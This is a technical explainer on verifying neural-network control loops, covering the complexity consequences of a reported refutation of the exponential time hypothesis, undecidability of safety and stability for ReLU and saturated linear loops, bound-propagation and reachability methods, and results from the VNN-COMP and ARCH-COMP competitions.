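The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On 26 October, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) steps, up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both results have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

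Froese and colleagues had concluded that piece-by-piece checking is essentially optimal, because no algorithm could reduce the exponent d by more than a constant factor. This is the main claim about network verification that has lost its support. It relied on a known consequence of ETH, that no algorithm finds a clique of size k in f(k)·n^o(k) steps. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow lists this consequence among those that have lost their basis, but he points out that it may still be true.

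The other hardness results use different assumptions, which the new algorithms leave alone.

| Claim about exact verification | Assumption | After October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No polynomial-time algorithm handles every network | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No algorithm takes f(d)·nᶜ steps with d inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| Random noise in the weights does not make every network easy | NP ⊄ BPP | Stands |
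| Checking every piece is essentially optimal | ETH | Unproved, since ETH is false |

"Stands" here means that the claim follows from an assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], that nobody has proved or refuted. ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1], so the assumption has lost one argument in its favour. But FPT ≠ W[1] does not imply ETH, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses FPT ≠ W[1] to recover many of the bounds that once relied on ETH.

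Molter describes a hypothesis, proposed by Stefan Szeider, that could restore the lost claim. It concerns a version of clique in which the vertices form a k × k grid and the clique must take one from each row. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves this problem in 2^o(k·log k) steps, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to solve it that fast in general. If the hypothesis holds, the old bound for clique follows, and so does the bound for verification, because the translation by Froese and colleagues keeps the number of inputs proportional to k.

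Lower bounds in terms of network size have barely changed. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is consistent with the new algorithms. It rules out solving satisfiability in 2^(L^0.99) steps for formulas of length L, or with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. They show that the same limit applies to any problem that 3-SAT translates into without much growth in size. The gadget network is about as large as its formula, so under this hypothesis exact verification also needs more than 2^(L^0.99) steps in the worst case, where L is now the length of the network's description.

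There is also no reason to expect the new algorithms to speed up verifiers. Fortnow notes that they don't improve on existing methods for Subset Sum, the problem of whether some of n given whole numbers add up to a given total. The best known algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) steps. A small network can encode Subset Sum, with one input and one x − ReLU(2x − 1) gadget per number and a weighted sum as a second output. A verifier whose running time was subexponential in the number of neurons would therefore be faster than every known algorithm for Subset Sum.

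Even for 3-SAT, the advance is purely theoretical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the stated bound uses exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula near that size.

### From the worst case to trained networks

None of these theorems shows that a given trained network is hard to verify. NP-hardness applies to the problem over all networks, and proving it requires only one family of hard networks, which in this case people built by hand from logical formulas. It also describes how running time grows, so it doesn't give a running time for any single network. Soltanalian states that the noise result doesn't predict how long a verifier takes on networks trained on a particular kind of data.

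3-SAT gives good reason to be cautious about inferring practical difficulty from NP-completeness. It is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, yet engineers routinely solve very large formulas with a method called conflict-driven clause learning. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat that method in practice. He adds that it is getting hard to name real problems, apart from codebreaking, that still need P = NP.

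How hard a network is to check depends largely on how many of its neurons can switch within the set of inputs being checked. In the two-neuron braking controller, neither neuron switches between 0 and 30 metres, so one check was enough. In a larger network, most neurons may likewise stay fixed over a small box of states, so the verifier only has to split on the rest. Smaller boxes help, but the number needed again grows quickly with dimension. Halving every side of a 12-dimensional box produces 4,096 boxes.

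There is no more support for the opposite inference, that training must produce networks that are easy to verify. Ordinary training rewards task performance and does not specifically limit how many neurons switch or keep a wide margin around the safety threshold. Soltanalian lists few switching neurons, a wide margin, monotonic behaviour and a fixed number of inputs as conditions under which verification might still take polynomial time, but someone has to show that such conditions hold for the network being checked.

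The hardness results constrain the design of verifiers. Unless P = NP, a sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must return "unknown" for some networks, and a sound and complete verifier must take more than polynomial time on some. In practice, both kinds work on many networks of the size used in controllers.

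## Why no algorithm can settle safety for all future time

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a verifier that checks a single step by working through all of them eventually finishes, though it can take impractically long. For a loop that may run forever, there is no such finite list of cases to check. Better tools cannot fix this, because Schilling and Zimmermann proved, as mentioned earlier, that no algorithm can decide for every ReLU network and plant whether the loop stays safe forever.

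### Undecidable problems

A yes-or-no problem is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time, however long. An *undecidable* problem has no such algorithm, so neither faster computers nor a proof that P = NP would help.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this problem is undecidable. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D runs on its own text, it stops exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

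Translating the halting problem into another problem proves that the second problem is undecidable, just as translating 3-SAT into a problem proves that it is NP-hard.

### A computer inside the loop

Schilling and Zimmermann translate from a very simple computer, the *two-counter machine*. It has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, c0 and c1, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is already 0, jump to a given instruction if a counter is 0, or stop. Unless it jumps or stops, the machine goes to the next instruction.

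Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two-counter machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Korda (2026) explains the main step in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*. The symbols on each side of the current tape position can be treated as the digits of a whole number. In base 10, appending a 7 to 425 means computing 10 × 425 + 7, and removing it means dividing by 10, which gives 425 with remainder 7. Loops of additions, subtractions and tests for zero can do both. This takes more than two counters, but Minsky packed several into one by storing their values a, b and c as the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ. The halting problem for two-counter machines is therefore undecidable too.

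In the control loop, the state consists of three numbers: the current line p and the two counters. The network needs a component that detects whether the machine is on a particular line ℓ. One choice of weights that works is

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1).

For whole numbers p, this sum is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. For example, if p is one more than ℓ, the sum is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The network has one detector for every line except the last, which holds the stop instruction. Each detector feeds a gadget for the instruction on its line.

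| Instruction on line ℓ | New line | New value of c0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 1 to c0 | p + a | c0 + a |
| Subtract 1 from c0 | p + a | ReLU(c0 − a) |
| Jump to line m if c0 = 0 | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(a − c0) | c0 |

In the jump gadget, ReLU(a − c0) is 1 if the machine is on line ℓ and the counter is 0, and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the new line is ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1) = m. When it is 0 and the machine is on line ℓ, the new line is ℓ + 1.

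If the machine is on some other line, a is 0 and the gadget returns its inputs unchanged. All K gadgets run at once, and their outputs sum to the correct new value plus K − 1 copies of the old one. The output layer subtracts those copies.

The network now computes one step of the machine. The plant copies the command, so the next state is u, and the feedback loop runs the program one instruction per time step. The loop starts at (0, 0, 0), and the forbidden states are those in which p is the line with the stop instruction. The loop reaches a forbidden state if and only if the machine stops. An algorithm that decided safety for all such loops would therefore decide the halting problem.

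For instance, a counter machine can check each even number from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. The loop built from that machine is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

The network can be small in most respects, with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The formulas above would fit into two hidden layers. Schilling and Zimmermann also give a version with one hidden layer, which places the six layers side by side in a single wide layer and uses the feedback to carry each one's output to the next. Each step of the machine then takes seven passes around the loop, and a marker that moves through seven extra state variables shows when the result is ready.

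There is also only one starting state. Simulation usually can't prove safety because it leaves some starting states untested. Here we can simulate the only one exactly, for as many steps as we like, but that still doesn't prove the loop is safe, because the machine might stop on the next step.

### Bounded states and limited precision

Safety remains undecidable even when the state is bounded. This matters because the counters may have to grow without limit, which no physical quantity can do. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) build networks with at most four neurons per layer and four state variables that always stay between 0 and 1. These networks simulate any Turing machine by storing its tape in the base-4 digits of two of the variables. They use only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves a gap between numbers with different first digits, so a continuous function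 can read the first digit.

Their result also covers loops that may start anywhere in a box. Most points in the box don't encode a tape, and the network might reach the forbidden set from one of them by accident. The fourth variable prevents this. It starts at 0, and once the network reads an invalid digit, it rises above 0 and stays there. The forbidden set contains only states where this variable is 0.

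These constructions require exact arithmetic. Representing a tape of 100 symbols takes a precision of 4⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁶⁰ and far finer than any sensor can measure. If the state consists of three 32-bit numbers, the loop has at most 2⁹⁶ states (about 8 × 10²⁸) and must eventually repeat one. Its safety is therefore decidable in principle, but in practice there are too many states to check one by one.

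Asking a less exact question does not always help either. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) considers nonlinear systems, including those that switch abruptly between modes, and allows a numerical tolerance δ in the conditions for stability. Even with this tolerance, stability over unlimited time is undecidable.

### The same result for stability

Engineers often ask whether a loop settles at its target rather than whether it avoids a forbidden set. A loop is *globally asymptotically stable* if it converges to the target from every start and stays close to the target whenever it starts close enough. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide this even for loops of the form

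x′ = sat(Ax),

where x′ is the next state and sat clips each entry to between −1 and 1.

The stability result took more work than the safety result, because stability concerns every starting state, including those that don't encode a state of the machine. Blondel and colleagues rely on a 1966 theorem by P. K. Hooper that no algorithm can tell whether a Turing machine stops from every configuration of its tape and internal state. Their loop includes a variable z, and while z is 1, the other variables simulate the machine. If the machine stops, or if the state doesn't encode a running machine, z falls to 0 and the other variables follow it to 0. The loop therefore converges from every starting state if and only if the machine stops from every configuration.

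Near the target nothing gets clipped, so the loop is x′ = Ax and the eigenvalue test determines whether it settles from nearby starts. The test gives very little information about starts further away. Blondel and colleagues show that the clipped loop's global stability is undecidable even when all the eigenvalues of A are 0. Without clipping, such a loop would reach the target exactly, in at most as many steps as it has state variables.

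The eigenvalue test is enough when A is symmetric. If all its eigenvalues are below 1 in size, multiplying by A shortens the state, and clipping cannot lengthen it. For continuous piecewise-linear loops, global stability is decidable with one state variable and undecidable with three. Blondel and colleagues left the case of two open.

The result also applies to neural networks, because two ReLU neurons can clip a value, as in the clipped linear controller earlier. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) again uses the plant whose next state equals its command. A network with one hidden layer and two neurons per state variable computes sat(Ax), so the closed loop is the one that Blondel and colleagues studied. Stability is therefore undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers.

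Korda's own method, which uses sums of squares of polynomials, looks for a certificate of a chosen size and can try a larger size if it finds none. But no algorithm can calculate from the plant and the weights what size will be enough. If one could, a program could decide stability by searching up to that size and reporting the loop as unstable if it found nothing, which no algorithm can do.

### Predictive control has the same problem

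Model predictive control, the standard industrial method, uses no neural network. At every step, the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the next N steps, where N is called the *horizon*. It finds the N commands that minimise a cost while keeping the predictions within given limits, applies the first command, then measures the new state and repeats the process. In the linear version, the model is linear and the cost is a weighted sum of squares of the states and commands.

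Löfberg proved that global stability is undecidable for these loops even with a horizon of one, and the main construction is short. Take the plant x′ = 2Ax + u, and let the controller minimise |u|² + |x′|² while keeping every entry of x′ between −1 and 1. Since u = x′ − 2Ax, the cost is

|x′ − 2Ax|² + |x′|² = 2|x′ − Ax|² + 2|Ax|².

The controller can't affect the last term, so the best next state is the point of the box closest to Ax. That point is sat(Ax), so the loop is again x′ = sat(Ax).

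Other versions of the construction limit only the commands, or let the controller exceed the limits with a penalty. In each version the optimisation problem has exactly one solution from every state, so the difficulty doesn't come from the optimiser failing or having to break ties. Nor does it come from the number of variables, since one construction always has three state variables and six inputs, and only the number and coefficients of its inequalities depend on the encoded machine. Löfberg leaves open whether the same difficulty can arise in a plant with a few state variables and a single input.

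All these loops switch repeatedly between linear rules, in an order that depends on the state. An engineer therefore doesn't avoid undecidability just by replacing a network with a conventional controller.

Stability can be undecidable even for smooth plants with no switching. Korda proved in 2026, with the help of AI systems, that no algorithm can decide whether trajectories that start near the target always stay near it, even for differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides and only five state variables. This confirmed a conjecture by the mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who had raised the question in 1976. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that no algorithm can decide whether trajectories converge from every starting point, even for polynomials of degree three, if there are enough variables.

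Even for a linear system, it can be hard to decide whether a trajectory of x(t+1) = Mx(t) ever lands exactly on a given plane through the target. This is a form of the Skolem problem, a longstanding open problem and one of the reasons *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* (2022) leaves some cases unresolved. The procedure for finding a linear controller's safe region avoids the problem because the loop is stable and the target lies strictly inside the allowed set, so after some number of steps the state stays too close to the target to break any limit.

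### Proofs for individual loops

Undecidability rules out a method that is right about every loop. Löfberg notes that a general method for predictive control must permit an inconclusive answer, rely on sufficient conditions, or run forever on some loops. But plenty of individual loops have simple proofs of safety. Consider this program:

- Line 0: add 1 to c0.
- Line 1: jump to line 0 if c1 = 0.
- Line 2: stop.

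The machine loops through the states (p, c0, c1) = (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. Simulation can't prove that it never reaches line 2, but an invariant set can. The set contains every state where the line number p is 0 or 1, c0 is any whole number and c1 is 0. From line 0 the machine goes to line 1, and from line 1 it returns to line 0 because c1 is still 0. One step from any state in the set therefore leads to another state in the set, so checking that step is enough to prove the loop safe forever, even though c0 never stops growing.

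Any proof format that a computer can check and that never proves a false statement leaves some safe loops without a proof. Suppose every safe loop had a proof in such a format. An algorithm could then alternate between simulating one more step of a counter-machine loop and checking the next possible proof. It would eventually find either a violation or a proof, so it would decide safety, which is impossible. This holds whether the format uses invariant sets, Lyapunov functions or all of standard mathematics. The argument gives no reason to think that a drone flown by a trained network is one of the loops without a proof.

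### What algorithms can still decide

A problem is *semi-decidable* if an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Finding violations is semi-decidable for many control loops. ReLU networks and piecewise-linear plants both map a polytope of states to finitely many polytopes, so an algorithm can compute the exact reachable set after each step and check whether it overlaps the forbidden set. The algorithm eventually finds any violation, but it never finishes on a safe loop that has no time limit. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for plants that switch between several linear modes, a class that includes models of adaptive cruise control.

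For x′ = sat(Ax), an algorithm can instead confirm stability whenever the loop is stable. It first checks that the eigenvalues of A are all below 1 in magnitude. It then computes the set of states the loop can reach from the box of states between −1 and 1 after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when that set lies strictly inside the box. From then on nothing gets clipped, so every trajectory converges. The procedure stops for every stable loop, as Blondel and colleagues show, but runs forever on an unstable one. They credit the idea to Eduardo Sontag.

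With a limit of T steps, computing the reachable sets always finishes, so safety for piecewise-linear plants is decidable. The difficulty depends on how T is written in the input. Bournez and colleagues show that for a repeated ReLU network the problem is NP-complete, as it is for a single step, if every time step adds to the length of the input. If T is written in ordinary digits, a million steps add only seven characters, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the class defined like NP but with exponential time in place of polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve such a problem, even if P equals NP.

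For some tasks, proving safety only up to a time limit loses very little. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of ACAS Xu in which an encounter begins when another aircraft comes within 8,000 feet and ends when it leaves that range. It assumes an encounter lasts at most 20 seconds, and the controller issues one command per second, so a proof has to cover only 20 steps. A car that drives for hours has no such natural end. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) notes that automatic tools for closed loops usually guarantee safety only up to a fixed time, and that their performance drops quickly as that time grows.

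### Networks with smooth activations

Exact computation of reachable sets relies on the network being piecewise linear. Many controllers instead use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or tanh. Both involve exponentials, which make it unclear whether even a single pass through the network is decidable.

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for verifying loops with neural-network controllers and shows that questions about a sigmoid network's outputs are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a class of networks that includes those with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons, verification is decidable if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition,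 multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question was still open in 2023.

Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability for networks with one hidden layer without relying on the conjecture, but they require eᵇ to be rational for every bias b in that layer. Computers store biases as rational numbers, and eᵇ is irrational for every rational b except 0. A trained network's biases would therefore usually need small changes before the theorem applied.

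Allowing a tolerance is more useful. For any tolerance δ > 0, an algorithm can either prove that a sigmoid network meets its requirement or find that it violates a version of the requirement tightened by δ. Few requirements need to be exact, so an engineer loses little by accepting this. Bournez and colleagues prove that, with a fixed tolerance, checking networks with sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth activations is NP-complete. This holds for a single pass and for T steps, as long as each step adds to the length of the input.

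## Computing where the system can go over a fixed time

Most automatic tools for closed loops prove safety for T steps by over-approximating the reachable set after each step. The proof succeeds if the bounds are tight enough, so most of the work goes into keeping them tight, first through the network and then over many steps.

### Bounding one pass through the network

Suppose two neurons receive the same input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference:

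y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0. Real networks contain many partial cancellations like this, which are too complicated to find by inspection, so a bounding method has to account for them automatically.

Interval arithmetic gives a loose bound here. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the difference between −1 and 1. As with the two-neuron braking controller, it does not account for both terms depending on the same input.

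Linear bounds keep track of x. If a neuron's input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies below the straight line u(x − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. It lies above the line αx for any slope α between 0 and 1, as Li and colleagues set out. (If the input can't change sign, the neuron is already linear and needs no approximation.) In the example the upper line is (x + 1)/2. To bound y from above, take the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second:

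y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx.

With α = 1/2, the x terms cancel and y is at most 1/2. By symmetry, y is at least −1/2, so the range is half as wide as before. With α = 0 or α = 1, the same calculation gives a range of ±1, which is no better than intervals. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the tool adjusts by gradient methods to get the tightest bound it can.

Splitting the input range at 0 removes the rest of the error. For x between 0 and 1 both neurons output x, and for x between −1 and 0 both output 0. Neither case needs an approximation, and y is exactly 0 in both.

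In a network with many layers, the method works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For a lower bound, the tool replaces each positively weighted neuron with its lower line and each negatively weighted neuron with its upper line. This leaves a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and the tool repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs are left. A linear function on a box takes its smallest value at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. The procedure takes about as much computation as one backward pass during training, but it needs the range of every neuron's input in advance. The tool gets these ranges by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

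The same method works for functions other than ReLU. For a product of two variables x and z with lower limits a and c, expanding (x − a)(z − c) ≥ 0 gives the linear lower bound xz ≥ cx + az − ac, and tangents and chords give linear bounds on a sine. The same program can therefore bound expressions that involve both the network and the plant, including the Lyapunov conditions in the next section.

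### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input box. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half, discarding every piece it can prove. The method is practical because proving one piece may avoid checking millions of smaller ones.

The simplest way to split the box is to halve its longest side. A better rule usually multiplies each side's width by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then halves the side with the largest product.

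Cutting up the inputs works for a controller with five of them, but not for an image with thousands. Verifiers then split on *unstable* neurons, the ones whose input could be positive or negative, and treat the two signs as separate cases. This brings a complication, which the example can illustrate. Suppose the verifier splits only on the first neuron and takes the case where its input is positive. The first neuron then outputs x, so the lower bound on y becomes

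x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2.

Over the original range, this bound falls to −1 at x = −1, an input that the case excludes. In this toy network, the verifier could shrink the range of x. In a deep network, the condition applies to an internal quantity, and no smaller box of inputs matches it exactly. The tool instead subtracts βx from the bound, for some β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 in this case, the subtraction can only lower the bound, so the bound stays valid. With β = 1/2, it becomes −1/2 for every x. These multipliers are the β in the tool's name, and it optimises them along with the slopes.

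In practice, the verifier first uses gradients to search for a violation, then computes bounds once without splitting, and only then starts to split.

Researchers can also use more computation on each bound and split less. Linear bounds treat each neuron separately, whereas semidefinite programs can also use relations between neurons. In *(DNN)^2*, Rosen (2026) studies a tighter version, the doubly non-negative program. It is too large for standard solvers at practical sizes, so Rosen factorises the problem to make it manageable. In experiments, the resulting bounds were consistently tighter than the standard semidefinite ones and often matched the exact answer. So far, though, methods that combine quick bounds with a lot of splitting have done better in competition.

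### The competition for single networks

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on networks alone, without a plant. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and found violations of another 1,082. It has won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues). The VNN-COMP 2025 report also notes that the best tools are converging on the same method, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

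The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but difficulty depends at least as much on the set of inputs as on network size. For the largest network, an image classifier, some properties allow only a single pixel to change. The ACAS Xu networks have just 300 neurons and five inputs, but their properties cover large parts of the input space. When researchers first verified these properties, each took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per property.

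One set of problems consists of random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, turned into networks much as in the hardness proof. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. The organisers know the answers in advance, so they use these networks to catch bugs in the verifiers.

A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and reports a property as proved when it finds no violation, had 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. That number rose to 437 when the organisers also accepted counterexamples that violate the property only within a tolerance of one millionth. No other tool had more than 20. The organisers considered the tolerance because rounding differs between machines, and some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another. A proof about exact real numbers can fail by such a margin on the hardware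 that runs the controller.

The 2026 competition included a set of small vision transformers, and its designers removed the images that a basic method could verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists at least a dozen properties in this set that only one tool proved, each in under 1.5 seconds. Other tools took between 5 and 68 seconds on the similar properties they could prove. Verification of single networks is still improving quickly, and the networks being verified are already much larger than most controllers.

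### Going around the loop

For a closed loop, the tool bounds the plant and the network together, one step at a time, starting each step from the set it computed for the previous one. That set includes some states the loop can't reach, and the next step treats them as reachable.

Feedback makes interval arithmetic's overestimate worse. For example, suppose a plant with one state variable follows x′ = x + u, and a network outputs u = −0.5x. Together they give x′ = 0.5x, so a starting range of −1 to 1 shrinks by half at every step. Interval arithmetic bounds x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds them to get −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps it gives a range of about ±58, when the true range is about ±0.001. The controller stabilises the plant only because its command depends on the state, and interval arithmetic ignores that dependence. A linear bound on the network's output in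 terms of x keeps the dependence and gives the correct range.

Even with tight bounds on the network, the computed set can grow far too large if the tool encloses it in a poorly fitting shape at each step. Suppose the loop has no network and simply rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. Start with the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it reaches from −√2 to √2 in both directions. The next step rotates that larger box, and the tool encloses it in a larger one still. Each step widens the box by a factor of √2, so after ten steps it is 32 times as wide as at the start and has 1,024 times the area. The true set stays the same size, and after ten rotations it matches the original square. Engineers call the growth of the box the *wrapping effect*.

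Cutting the starting set into pieces reduces both kinds of error, because the errors are smaller on smaller pieces. But in the rotation example, the error still grows by a factor of 32 for each piece, so for long runs a tool needs a better way to describe the set.

### Zonotopes, Taylor models and integer programs

A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The starting square needs two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear map simply moves the vectors, so a zonotope passes through any number of rotations without error. Going through a ReLU that can switch does cost something. On the range from −1 to 1, the ReLU's output is

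x/2 + 1/4 + e/4,

where e is a new number between −1 and 1 that stands for the approximation error. In the two-neuron example, each neuron gets its own e. The x terms cancel and the difference of the two error terms lies within ±1/2, which is the same result as with linear bounds. Every switching neuron at every step adds another vector, so eventually the tool has to merge some of them, and merging enlarges the set. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which also allow products of these numbers and can therefore describe curved sets.

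A *Taylor model* represents the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that bounds the error. This suits smooth nonlinear plants. For an angle x within half a radian of zero, x − x³/6 approximates sin x with an error below 0.0003. A ReLU has a kink where no such expansion exists, so tools that use Taylor models for the plant bound the network by other means. CROWN-Reach, which builds on the work behind α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. Both must convert between the two representations at every control step.

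*Mixed-integer programs* avoid approximating the ReLU. If a neuron's input x lies between l and u, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z),

where z is 0 or 1. Setting z = 1 forces y = x, and z = 0 forces y = 0. One program can contain several steps of the loop, with piecewise-linear bounds for the plant, so it loses very little. The cost is the number of yes-or-no variables. A controller with 300 ReLU neurons over 20 steps can need 6,000 of them. The solver is then doing branch and bound as well, but without fast parallel bounds.

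| Method | What it keeps | Where it struggles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes | Only the range of each variable | Rotation, and feedback over many steps |
| Zonotopes | Linear relations between variables | Every switching neuron adds a vector |
| Taylor models | A polynomial in the starting state | Kinks, and growth of the error interval |
| Integer programs | Every case of every ReLU | Large networks and many steps |

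### Results on closed loops in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of the yearly competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax took part. They ran on the same hardware and worked on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. This table gives the time, in seconds, that each tool took to prove the requirement.

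| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | no proof | no result |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | no proof | 67 | 825 | no result |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | no proof | no result |
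| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no result | no proof | no result |

The set of proved, refuted and undecided problems is essentially unchanged from 2025. The main improvement was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

The tools can also show that a requirement does not hold. In the airplane benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a starting state from which the plane leaves its permitted range. CORA and JuliaReach confirm the violation with reachable sets, because an ordinary simulation has rounding and integration errors.

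The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Within 5 seconds, the controller has to bring the altitude from near 0 to between 0.94 and 1.06. Each of the three positions and three velocities can start anywhere in a range of ±0.4. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach proved it only for ±0.004, a range 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, which makes the volume a trillion times smaller. A tool's performance is therefore hard to predict from the problem alone.

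The navigation benchmark is the best evidence in the competition that training can make verification easier. Its two controllers steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal, and both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Training for the second used whole sets of nearby states instead of single points, which discourages the network from changing its output sharply between neighbouring states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the first controller, and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. Verification time dropped for every tool that handled both, although one pair of networks isn't enough to establish how much the method would help on other tasks.

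Training a controller to be robust does not guarantee that it is safe. The double pendulum has two controllers, and the one called "more robust" violates its requirement, though that requirement is stricter than the other controller's.

For 40 seconds, the docking spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. No tool proved this for the full starting set, although simulations suggest that it holds. Although the plant is linear and has only four state variables, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. CORA's computed set also grows very large over time.

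The small margin between the spacecraft's speed and the speed limit probably matters as well. In the worst starting state, the spacecraft is 70 metres away along each axis and moves at 0.28 metres per second along each. Its overall speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an error of 2 per cent is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved, which lowers the worst starting speed to about half the limit.

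The difficulty in the cart-pole benchmark is instead the number of steps. The controller issues 50 commands per second for 10 seconds, so the bounds have to stay tight enough to be useful over 500 control steps. Only CORA completed the proof, and only after shrinking the starting range to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 per cent of the volume.

Some of the proofs also cover a simplified problem. The tool immrax treats the network as responding continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which changes the result for a single pendulum from safe to unsafe. In VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark, a pilot may respond to an instruction by accelerating at any of several rates, and the requirement covers every combination of choices. The tools instead used a fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle rate, or always the rate that brings the aircraft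 closer together. The system is safe under the first rule but unsafe under the second when the initial climb rate is −22.5 feet per second.

### CLIPPER and the discrete-time version

Most of these tools handle the network and the plant with different mathematics. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that combines both in one graph covering all T steps. It gives each nonlinear part of the plant a pair of linear bounds, so the backward method described above can run from the last step to the starting state without a break. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split on a neuron, the starting state, or the state at an intermediate step. With the same number of pieces, splitting at both the start and intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only at the start.

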